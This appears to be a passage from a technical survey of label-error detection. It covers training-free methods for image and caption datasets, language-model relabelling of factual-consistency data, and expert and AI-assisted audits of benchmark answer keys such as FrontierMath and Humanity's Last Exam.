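The tuned version of LEMON chooses its settings to maximise F1 on validation examples whose errors are already known. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four sets of class labels with human or web errors, and on four sets of image–text pairs in which they had swapped about 40% of the texts for others that shared a noun, category or diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC.

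| Dataset | CLIP similarity | Deep k-NN | LEMON, fixed | LEMON, tuned | Trained comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.983 (AUM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.923 (AUM) |
| miniImageNet | 0.893 | 0.832 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.851 (Datamap) |
| Stanford Cars | 0.698 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.722 (Datamap) |
| Flickr30k | 0.948 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.945 | 0.986 (CapFilt) |
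| MSCOCO | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.920 | 0.956 | 0.993 (CapFilt) |
| MM-IMDb, film posters and plots | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.827 (CapFilt) |
| MIMIC-CXR, X-rays and reports | 0.641 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.704 | 0.497 (CapFilt) |

AUM and Datamap train a classifier on the suspect labels and track its confidence in each label during training. CapFilt learned from clean MSCOCO captions how to recognise bad ones. It is the best method on everyday photographs but no better than guessing on X-rays.

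On six of the eight datasets, the tuned version of LEMON beat every method that needs no training. The largest gains were 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.3 points on the X-rays. It tied with another CLIP-based method on miniImageNet and came just behind CLIP similarity on Flickr30k. With fixed settings, LEMON beat all the training-free methods on only three datasets, and it did worse than CLIP similarity on three of the four caption datasets. CLIP similarity is therefore often the better choice for captions when there are no checked labels.

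The tuned results in the table used validation sets of 1,014 to 24,710 examples with checked labels. In a separate test on the caption datasets, tuning with 100 to 500 examples was enough to beat the fixed settings. But on the three datasets where the fixed version trailed CLIP similarity, tuning with that many examples only brought LEMON level with CLIP similarity.

Neighbours help much more with class labels than with captions. On CIFAR-10, s_n alone had an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.922 for the image–caption distance. On Flickr30k, s_n alone had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.948 for the image–caption distance. The X-rays were the only dataset where using all three parts worked far better than using any two. A CLIP model trained only on these X-rays, including the mismatched reports, did better still, reaching 0.770 with fixed settings.

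Zhang and colleagues also compared LEMON with VDC, in which a language model writes questions about each caption and a vision model answers them. On MSCOCO, VDC had an AUROC of 0.941 but took about 4.5 seconds per pair, compared with 0.02 seconds for LEMON. This test used open models with seven or eight billion parameters, far weaker than current ones.

### Training on the filtered captions

To test whether filtering improves a trained model, Zhang and colleagues removed the 40% most suspect captions and fine-tuned a captioning model on the rest. They measured BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with reference captions. On MSCOCO, the score rose from 35.0 without filtering to 38.0 with tuned LEMON, about the same as with entirely clean captions (37.9). On Flickr30k, it rose from 27.9 to 29.5, compared with 31.0 for clean captions. Filtering by CLIP similarity gave 37.8 and 29.6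 respectively, so LEMON's better ranking made almost no difference to the scores. The amount removed matched the known noise rate in both cases, but a user would normally have to guess that rate.

Heavy filtering of web data lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in another. Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP models on all 2.9 million image–caption pairs in CC3M and on the million pairs that fixed LEMON scored as least likely to be mislabelled. Average zero-shot accuracy was 14.1% with all the data and 10.8% with the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an imprecise caption can still teach useful associations between words and images. On DataComp, a benchmark for data filtering, a model trained on 3.5 million selected pairs averaged 16.8%, compared with a published result of 13.2% without filtering.

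### Finding real errors

Results with 40% artificial noise are a poor guide to precision on an ordinary dataset. Zhang and colleagues therefore took four datasets as published, selected the 200 images that each method ranked as most suspect, and checked them by hand without knowing which method had selected which image.

| Dataset | CLIP similarity, confirmed wrong | LEMON, confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|
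| CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Flickr30k | 32.5% | 41.0% |
| MSCOCO | 19.5% | 25.5% |

LEMON did better on every dataset, though with 200 images per method, only the difference on CIFAR-100 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Nine in ten of its CIFAR-10 flags were false alarms, even though its AUROC on the noisier version of that dataset was about 0.98. The 2021 audit put the noise rate of the original CIFAR-10 test set at only 0.54%.

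For these results, Zhang and colleagues used settings they had tuned on the same datasets with artificial noise, rather than the standard fixed settings. Tuning this way doesn't require anyone to check labels, because the person who adds the errors knows where they are, but it still adapts the method to each dataset.

LEMON did less well in an outside test. Ovcharenko and Schelter (2025), in *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images*, took product tables with a photograph for each row and changed one attribute, such as the colour, in half of the test rows. They turned each row into a sentence so that LEMON could treat it as a caption. LEMON's F1 score was between 0.42 and 0.52 on the four datasets, while flagging every row would have scored 0.67. On two datasets its precision was about 0.50, no better than picking rows at random. The best of the trained methods, which could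 learn from clean rows, had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.89. One wrong word in a long description probably changes the embedding very little, which may explain LEMON's low scores.

Training on small errors can solve this problem, but it requires task-specific supervision. In *SELECT*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) check transcriptions of text in photographs, such as street signs, where a single wrong character is an error. They trained a pretrained image-and-text model on transcriptions with added, deleted, replaced or swapped characters, and had it process each character separately. It found artificial errors of this kind with an F1 score of 0.98.

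### When the label is a box

In object detection, a label consists of a class and a box around the object. The class can be wrong, the box can be in the wrong place, or an object may have no box. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues applied SimiFeat to such labels by cropping each box and embedding the crop as a separate image. They compared five pretrained models, including two versions of CLIP.

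This approach cannot find missing boxes, because it only cuts out objects that have boxes. An earlier clean-up of VOC2012, a widely used set of photographs, corrected 3,215 missing boxes, 53 misplaced ones and 13 wrong classes, so missing boxes made up 98% of the known errors.

Wrong classes were much easier to find. When Sieberichs and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the classes in the cleaned dataset, the F1 score was about 0.95 with the CLIP and DINO models (DINO learns from images without labels). But when they instead changed classes to the next one on a fixed list, F1 fell to about 0.6 at high noise rates. People make up almost half of the objects in VOC2012, and the class after "person" on the list was "potted plant". Mislabelled people therefore outnumbered real potted plants, so the neighbours' votes supported the wrong label.

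Many misplaced boxes went undetected, even when 40% of the boxes were in the wrong place. Detection improved when the boxes were further from their correct positions. DINOv2, one of the best models at finding wrong classes, was the worst at finding misplaced boxes, while the older ResNet-34 did fairly well. A model that represents all dogs similarly will probably represent half a dog in much the same way, which would make a box that cuts off half the dog hard to detect.

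False alarms were a major problem at realistic noise rates. On the cleaned VOC2012, before artificial errors were added, each model flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 boxes. Manual inspection of all the flagged boxes found only 63 real errors. Most of the false alarms were objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture.

On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes with its original errors, the smaller CLIP model flagged 4,272 boxes, of which 938 (22%) had errors. These included 655 wrong classes but only 68 misplaced boxes. Of the 655, 589 were boxes labelled "Don't care", which marks areas with ambiguous or unlabelled objects, so it is debatable whether all of them are errors. The five models together found 1,195 wrong classes, far more than any single model, but only 100 of these were boxes with other labels.

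To find missing boxes, a method needs a detector that proposes its own boxes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people search 1,497 KITTI images for every pedestrian. Counting only clear cases at least 25 pixels high, they found 218 pedestrians without a box and 112 with a badly placed one, in images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. The detector YOLOX proposed boxes for 186 of these 330 errors, and Cascade R-CNN did so for 260. When Penquitt and colleagues also counted smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

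## Factual-consistency datasets: asking language models to label again

Zero-shot relabelling does not need the existing labels, unlike loss ranking and neighbour votes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used it to check samples from four datasets. Slightly under half of the labels the models disagreed with were wrong, and the share was higher when the models were confident.

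### The procedure

The four datasets belong to TRUE, a benchmark that puts 11 datasets into one format. Each example pairs a source text with a second text and is labelled 1 if the second is factually consistent with the source and 0 if not. MNBM contains machine-written summaries of news articles, BEGIN contains replies from dialogue systems, VitaminC contains claims about Wikipedia sentences, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases.

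Nahum and colleagues gave each example to GPT-4 and PaLM2 with four differently worded prompts, and asked for a single character, 0 or 1. (They also ran the smaller models Llama 3 and Mistral, but the main results leave these out.) Each of the eight combinations m of model and prompt gives a probability p_m(c | x) for each label c, and the ensemble averages them:

p(c | x) = (1/8) Σ p_m(c | x).

The label with the higher average is the ensemble's answer, and that average is its confidence. The method flags an example if the ensemble's answer differs from the dataset's label and its confidence is above a chosen threshold.

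One source text in BEGIN introduces Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labelled the reply inconsistent (0), but the ensemble gave consistent (1) a probability of 0.98, and human experts agreed with the ensemble. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would catch this error but miss one in MNBM. In that source text, a 15-year-old drove a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends, but in the summary he drove a taxi. The dataset labelled the summary 1, and the ensemble's confidence in 0 was only 0.81.

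With two possible labels, high confidence in one means low probability for the other, so this method ranks disputed labels in the same order as their loss would. With more than two labels, the rankings can differ. The model may give a label a low probability but divide the rest among several alternatives, and a confidence threshold would then not flag the label.

### Disagreements and confirmed errors

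The test sample had 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the paper's authors acted as experts and reviewed every example on which the ensemble and the dataset disagreed, however confident the ensemble was. They saw neither label, worked separately at first and then discussed their differences. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Disagreements | Confirmed errors | Precision of disagreement | Lower bound on noise rate, full dataset |
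|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 (39.4%) | 27 (16.9%) | 43% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | 55 (34.4%) | 34 (21.2%) | 62% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | 28 (17.5%) | 13 (8.1%) | 46% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 36 (22.5%) | 10 (6.2%) | 28% | 3.0% |
| All four | 182 (28.4%) | 84 (13.1%) | 46% | |

The lower bounds come from 95% confidence intervals.

The task is also hard for people. Before their discussion, the two experts agreed on 75.7% of the examples, and afterwards on 93.2%. Most of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one expert had noticed a discrepancy that the other had missed. (These figures cover 222 examples, 40 more than the disagreement rates imply, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

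Some of the 84 errors may be ambiguous examples, because the gold label had to be one of two options. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, added a third category for ambiguous examples. They had four language models check 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and kept those where at least one model rejected the label and three model judges approved its reasoning. That left 344 examples for human review, which took about four minutes each. Of these, 117 (34%) had wrong labels, 68 (20%) were model errors and 159 (46%) were ambiguous. However, the reviewers read the model's reasoning, so a plausible argument may have persuaded some of them.

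Vague categories lower precision further. In *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026), annotators labelled sentences from Texas criminal cases as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. GPT-4 then checked 4,042 of these labels and flagged 1,058, but reviewers confirmed only 273 of the flagged labels (26%) as errors. Wang and colleagues estimate that 785 labels were wrong in total, but their reviewers also rejected exactly 785 flags, so the estimate is doubtful.

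### Confidence and calibration

When the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels in the TRUE datasets were wrong, compared with 46% of all disputed labels. When Nahum and colleagues tested each model separately, precision rose clearly with confidence for Llama 3 but much less for Mistral, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

Calibration tries to make such thresholds meaningful. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, calibrate language models with Platt scaling, which computes the confidence as

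c = σ(a·z + b).

Here z is the average raw score of the tokens in the model's answer, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The numbers a and b are fitted on half of the data so that c predicts whether the model's answers match the labels. On the other half of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the average gap between a small Llama model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. Fitting a and b is a light form of task-specific supervision, and wrong labels can distort it, because a model whose correct answers differ from those labels looks overconfident.

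Hao and colleagues then flag a label only if two models reject it and each model's answer is among its most confident. They sort each model's answers by confidence into 15 equal groups, and the user chooses how many of the top groups to include. With Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, precision fell as confidence fell on MMLU, ARC's science questions and MBPP's programming problems. However, GPT-4o judged which flags were correct, so these results show only that a third model agreed with the first two more often when they were more confident.

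On ImageNet, the method used two image models, and people did check 1,000 flagged images. Precision again fell as confidence fell. Of the labels that only this method flagged, 66.5% were wrong, compared with 53.7% of those that only confident learning flagged. The labels counted as wrong include cases such as a photograph of several objects with a label for just one.

Platt scaling normally keeps a model's answers in the same order, so it does not change which ones fall into the top groups. On the language datasets, the method therefore relies on agreement between the two models and their relative confidence. Calibration matters more when using a fixed threshold such as 95%, or when averaging models that are overconfident to different degrees.

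A model's confidence also depends on whether it is shown the alternatives. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had language models write reasons for each possible label of the 500 sentence pairs in VariErr NLI, then score those reasons from 0 to 1. Llama-70B's scores averaged 0.85 when it scored one reason at a time, but 0.65 when it scored all of its reasons for a pair together. Dropping labels whose reasons all scored below about 0.8 generally brought the remaining labels closest to the answers of 100 crowd workers. Higher thresholds began to remove valid labels.

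### Errors that the models and the dataset share

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label as the gold label whenever the ensemble agreed with it, so the experts' corrections don't show how many of those 458 labels are wrong. The ensemble's recall against these gold labels is 100% by definition, but its true recall is unknown. It found 79% of the errors if 5% of the 458 labels are wrong, and 65% if 10% are.

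The crowd workers in the study could not fill this gap. Three of them labelled each example in a set of 400, but their agreement was close to chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07), even though Nahum and colleagues had rejected almost half of the submitted work.

The gold labels also affect the evidence for using an ensemble. Nahum and colleagues found that error detection improved as they added models and prompts. In the TRUE datasets, part of this improvement results from how errors are counted. An error counts only if the full ensemble rejected the label, so the full ensemble cannot miss any of the counted errors, while a smaller one can.

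Their results on SummEval avoid this problem. Both crowd workers and experts had rated all 1,600 of its machine-written summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Nahum and colleagues treated the crowd's ratings as the original labels and the experts' ratings as the gold labels. Larger ensembles again did better. When the ensemble (here GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash) differed from the crowd by more than one point, the experts' rating was more often closer to the ensemble's than to the crowd's, at every level of confidence.

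Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal exam question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. When there are only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong always give the same label.

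A model may also have seen the dataset during pretraining. Nahum and colleagues argue that this would make it repeat the dataset's errors instead of finding them. If so, the errors they confirmed are still errors, but the model could have missed more.

### Model scores on corrected labels

Correcting the test labels changed the ranking of nine models, six of which appear in the table. AUROC measures how well a model ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones. The NLI model is a version of DeBERTa-v3 that was first trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned both DeBERTa models on the original training labels and used the others zero-shot.

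| Model | AUROC, original labels | AUROC, corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3 → 1 |
| NLI model, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 → 2 |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4 → 4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7 → 6 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 → 8 |

The fine-tuned models had apparently learned some of the dataset's mistakes. Among the examples whose labels stayed the same, 36% were consistent, and DeBERTa-v3 called 35% of them consistent. Among the corrected examples, 58% were consistent, but the model called only 36% of them consistent.

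The gains measured for GPT-4 and PaLM2 are probably overstated, because their predictions determined which labels the experts reviewed. The corrections could only raise the ensemble's accuracy, which rose from 72% to 85% by the counts above. If 5% of the unreviewed labels are also wrong, the true figure is about 81%, which is still a clear improvement. GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were not in the ensemble, also gained, although similar models may share the ensemble's mistakes.

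Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had helped find errors. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place out of nine. OpenAI's o1, used zero-shot, rose from third to second.

### Filtering, flipping or human review

Once a method has flagged a training label, a person can review it, or a program can remove the example (filtering) or switch the label (flipping). With two possible labels, flipping reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, meaning precision is above 50%. Flipping all 182 disputed labels in the test sample would have corrected 84 and made 98 correct labels wrong. At a precision of two thirds, flipping corrects two labels for each new error it introduces.

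Filtering can work with much lower precision, because it lowers the noise rate as long as flagged labels are wrong more often than labels in general. But filtering out all the disputed examples would have removed 28% of the sample, including 98 correct labels.

Nahum and colleagues tried both flipping and filtering on the training data, which had up to 840 examples per dataset. They fine-tuned the two DeBERTa models five times for each setting and tested them on the corrected test labels. Results improved as the confidence threshold rose, and at high thresholds both methods beat training on the original labels, by up to 4%. Flipping or removing random examples did not produce this gain. At high confidence, flipping worked better than filtering, which Nahum and colleagues attribute to the fact that it keeps more data. Nobody checked the training labels, so the share of correct flips is unknown.

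Zuo and colleagues also filtered training data, in their case for a model meant to predict how often people choose each label rather than a single correct answer. They found that removing the labels rejected by language models helped the fine-tuned model more than removing the labels that human annotators had withdrawn.

### Using a model to direct human reviewers

Human review costs more than filtering or flipping, but a model can rank the labels so that reviewers check the most doubtful ones first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic. Two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items, and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery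 and enjoyable activities." Its formula had the condition backwards and meant that every relaxing vacation includes both.

The reviewers did not see the output of the models that Brunello and colleagues later tested. Correcting the formulas and the definitions of their symbols still raised Gemma 4's measured accuracy at translating FOLIO from 51% to 74%. This supports Nahum and colleagues' view that wrong labels can make language models look worse than they are.

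To set the order of review, a model receives the sentence, its formula and the meanings of the symbols, and answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Unless it answers "yes", it also writes a replacement formula, which goes into the dataset straight away. A reviewer then checks the unreadable outputs first, then the examples marked "uncertain", "no" and "yes", in that order. Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who corrects every error, and measured how much of each dataset the reviewer must check before 90% of the formulas are right.

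| Starting point and order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 rewrites every formula, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 judges each formula and replaces doubtful ones, most doubtful first | about 20% | about 5% |

On MALLS, the reviewer has less to check mostly because Gemma 4 can write correct formulas. Rewriting alone cuts the share to check from 76% to 29%. On FOLIO, Gemma 4's judgements of the existing formulas matter more. Weaker models reduce the work less. With GPT-4o-mini and the best prompts for this method, the reviewer has to check 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS.

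People had checked every item in this study, so unlike the TRUE experiment, it can also measure the errors that a model accepts. Gemma 4 accepted about half of the formulas, and over 97% of those were correct. But about 10% of the accepted formulas in the two datasets were wrong when averaged over three models and all prompts, so leaving accepted labels unchecked is much safer with a strong model.

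Automatic replacements also spoiled up to 5% of the formulas in a third dataset, where all 213 were already correct. Brunello and colleagues recommend testing a model on a small checked sample before using it on a new dataset. The savings may be smaller in practice than in the simulation, because real reviewers make mistakes. The two reviewers initially disagreed about whether the original formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items.

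## FrontierMath and other exams: checking answer keys with AI

Checking the answer to a research-level mathematics problem can take an expert days, whereas a person can check the label of a film review in under a minute. Errors in the answer keys of difficult exams can therefore survive careful review. In 2026, several groups used AI to look for these errors, and the publisher of one mathematics test then corrected or removed 42% of the test's problems.

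### The revision of FrontierMath

In *FrontierMath* (2024), Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson of the research organisation Epoch AI presented several hundred unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Each answer is a number or another exact mathematical object that a script can check, and the chance of guessing it is meant to be below 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. In a second review of a random subsample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, an error rate that Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to ImageNet's.

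According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review in the benchmark's technical report covered 35 problems and found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. Two in 35 is close to 1 in 20, so the early estimate apparently counted only the wrong answers. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers is wide, from 0.7% to 19%. If missing assumptions are included, up to 8 of the 35 problems (23%) had a fault that could make a correct solver disagree with the key.

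Later, models' answers helped to reveal errors. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch AI found faults in two problems. Epoch AI explains in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5.2 Pro deserved credit for both.

A systematic AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 came out on 12 June. The table combines the figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

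| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (43%) | 19 (38%) | 147 (42%) |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Faulty Tier 4 problems were much harder to repair than those in the lower tiers. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

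A third of 350 is about 117, 30 fewer than the 147 problems that Epoch AI eventually changed. The human reviewers may have found further errors, or version 2 may also correct faults that the AI review did not class as fatal. The notices do not explain the difference. They also omit the name of the AI model, its prompts, the number of flags the reviewers upheld, and the number of corrections that changed an answer rather than the wording of a problem. The precision and recall of the AI review are therefore unknown.

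The revision raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements. Before the revision, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). If every fault in Tiers 1–3 had caused the script to reject the right answer, a perfect solver would have scored only about 57%, so 50% may have been close to the highest possible score. A wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem correctly. It distorts the ranking much more when some models reproduce its wrong answer, as the larger networks did on ImageNet.

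### Physics questions re-graded by experts

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists work out why grading software had rejected answers. They distinguished benchmark errors (the question or reference answer is faulty), grader errors (the software rejects a correct answer) and model errors.

The table covers four sets of questions. Three come from public exercises and exams. The fourth, HLE-Physics, contains the text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test written by experts. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed. The model had one attempt at each question in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and up to five at each question in the other two sets.

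| Set | Questions | Failed and audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

In the three public-source sets, 148 of the 152 audited cases (97%) were benchmark or grader errors. However, 91 of the 148 were grader errors, which are not errors in the answer key. For instance, PHYBench's software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. Some of the 57 benchmark errors are faults in the question rather than the answer. One question in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed.

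Benchmark errors were far more common in HLE-Physics. One question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative, yet the answer key was −√2. The correct answer is 2 − √2. The question writers derived the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake at the end.

Physics PhD students reviewed these four sets. They saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which could have influenced them. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and chose different categories for 56 (29%), which a third review settled. Most of these disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. On 22 questions (11%), the students disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

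Ansari and colleagues then removed the questions with benchmark errors and retested the models with a different grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing questions the model had failed is enough to explain this increase, because 47.3% of the original 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the students' verdicts on the 86 removed questions.

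### Checking the problem, answer and explanation separately

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, whether or not models had failed them. Outside experts judged separately whether each problem was well posed, its final answer correct, and its written explanation sound. Several models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.

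In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to each question that seemed fixable. They corrected the problem first, then the explanation, then the answer, and tried to preserve what the question was meant to test. Models generated further candidate repairs and checked the results, but experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", each with a note on why it is in doubt and what kind of specialist could resolve the doubt.

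The experts used the models' attempts only as a warning sign. If several strong models all failed a question, the experts could recheck it, but they did not treat agreement between the models and the key as proof that the key was right.

The number of revised questions is not a count of wrong answers, because some needed only a better explanation, which does not affect scores. On questions where the problem or answer changed, models gained 30 to 40 percentage points. Over the whole text-only test, they gained about 8 to 12 points. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a changed problem or answer. (One corrected key had placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of eye muscles, in the wrong part of the brainstem.)

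Only one of the two expert audits had a category for uncertain cases. For the physics questions that did not pass their first stage, Zhai and colleagues judged 30% of the problem statements valid and marked most of the others uncertain. The PhD students assigned a cause to all 98 HLE-Physics questions they reviewed, so other experts might have been uncertain about some of the 86 they counted as benchmark errors.

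### Audits in which models give the verdict

Expert review is expensive, and two other audits in 2026 used models to judge possible errors as well as to flag them. Both audits used a second opinion to reduce false alarms.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve language models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve were marked wrong on 107 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Such agreement suggests that the key is wrong, but the models could also share a mistake.

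Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, audited the answer keys to 612 questions, presented in random order: the 107 that every model failed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from the 1,448 that every model answered correctly. It was not told which group a question came from or what the other models had answered, and it answered each question before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined every flagged question. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

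| Group | Questions | First flags | Flags that stood | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous question or equally good alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by all twelve | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 136 initial flags, 125 were upheld, but only 25 were for a wrong or outdated answer key. The other 100 were for questions on which careful people might disagree.

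The defender is meant to counter a model's tendency to find faults when asked to look for them. It can only withdraw flags, so it can raise precision but not recall. It rejected only 11 flags here, which could mean that the auditor was usually right or that the defender made the same mistakes. Only clinicians could determine which, and Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions for them to review. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left their ranking unchanged, except for breaking a tie between two models.

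The other audit required agreement among three models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes how the Jais Team checked 15 sets of Arabic test questions, with 69,168 items in total. The team first collected every item that at least one of several strong models had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each of these independently. The team removed an item only if all three found a fault serious enough to prevent reliable answering or scoring, even if they disagreed about what the fault was.

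This removed 3,634 items (5.3%). The share removed ranged from 0.6% of a set on Arab culture to 18.2% of a medical set. For about half of the removed items, at least two of the three models flagged the key as wrong. Translation had caused some of the errors. In one arithmetic question, a girl writes out the alphabet repeatedly, and the solver must find the total number of letters. The key was 130, which assumes the 26 letters of the English alphabet, but the Arabic alphabet has 28, which makes the answer 140.

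Requiring all three models to reject an item before removing it protects good questions but misses more bad ones. If each model caught 80% of faulty items and wrongly rejected 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes were independent, the three together would remove 51% of the faulty items and 0.1% of the sound ones. Models that share misconceptions would wrongly remove more sound items. Arabic speakers reviewed only a random sample of the removed items, so the 5.3% is based mostly on the models' judgments.

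### Wrong keys that models reproduce

Checking only the questions that models fail saves work, because a strong model's failure is some evidence that the key is wrong. But when a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it is marked correct and nobody checks the question. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its audit could not detect faults in items that all the selected models had answered "correctly".

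The size of this blind spot depends partly on the type of question. On FrontierMath, a model will rarely match a wrong key by luck. It would have to repeat the author's mistake or have learned the key in training. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in version 1 of Tiers 1–3, and a model trained on those solutions could learn the wrong answers among them. Epoch AI found no clear sign that GPT-5.4 Pro had an advantage on the problems available to OpenAI. The model solved 52% of those in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the ones Epoch AI had held out, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can easily match a wrong key by chance, and public exams often circulate online with their answers.

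Selecting failed questions also makes the error rate among audited items much higher than the rate in the whole test.

| Audit | Faulty, among audited questions | Faulty, as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Three public-source physics sets | 57 of 152 (38%) | 57 of 300 (19%) |
| HLE-Physics | 86 of 98 (88%) | 86 of 202 (43%) |
| Medical questions (verdicts by models) | 125 of 612 (20%) | 125 of 3,076 (4%) |

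If the verdicts are right, the last column gives minimum rates, because the unaudited questions may contain further errors.

Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem in two more physics benchmarks by reviewing questions regardless of how models answered them. Experts found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they reviewed from CritPt, which covers many areas of research physics. They repaired all but three of the faulty questions. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the experts derived their own, and the 21 faults are in the questions rather than the answer key. Reviewers for both benchmarks were also asked to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, which made them less likely to accept a plausible mistake.

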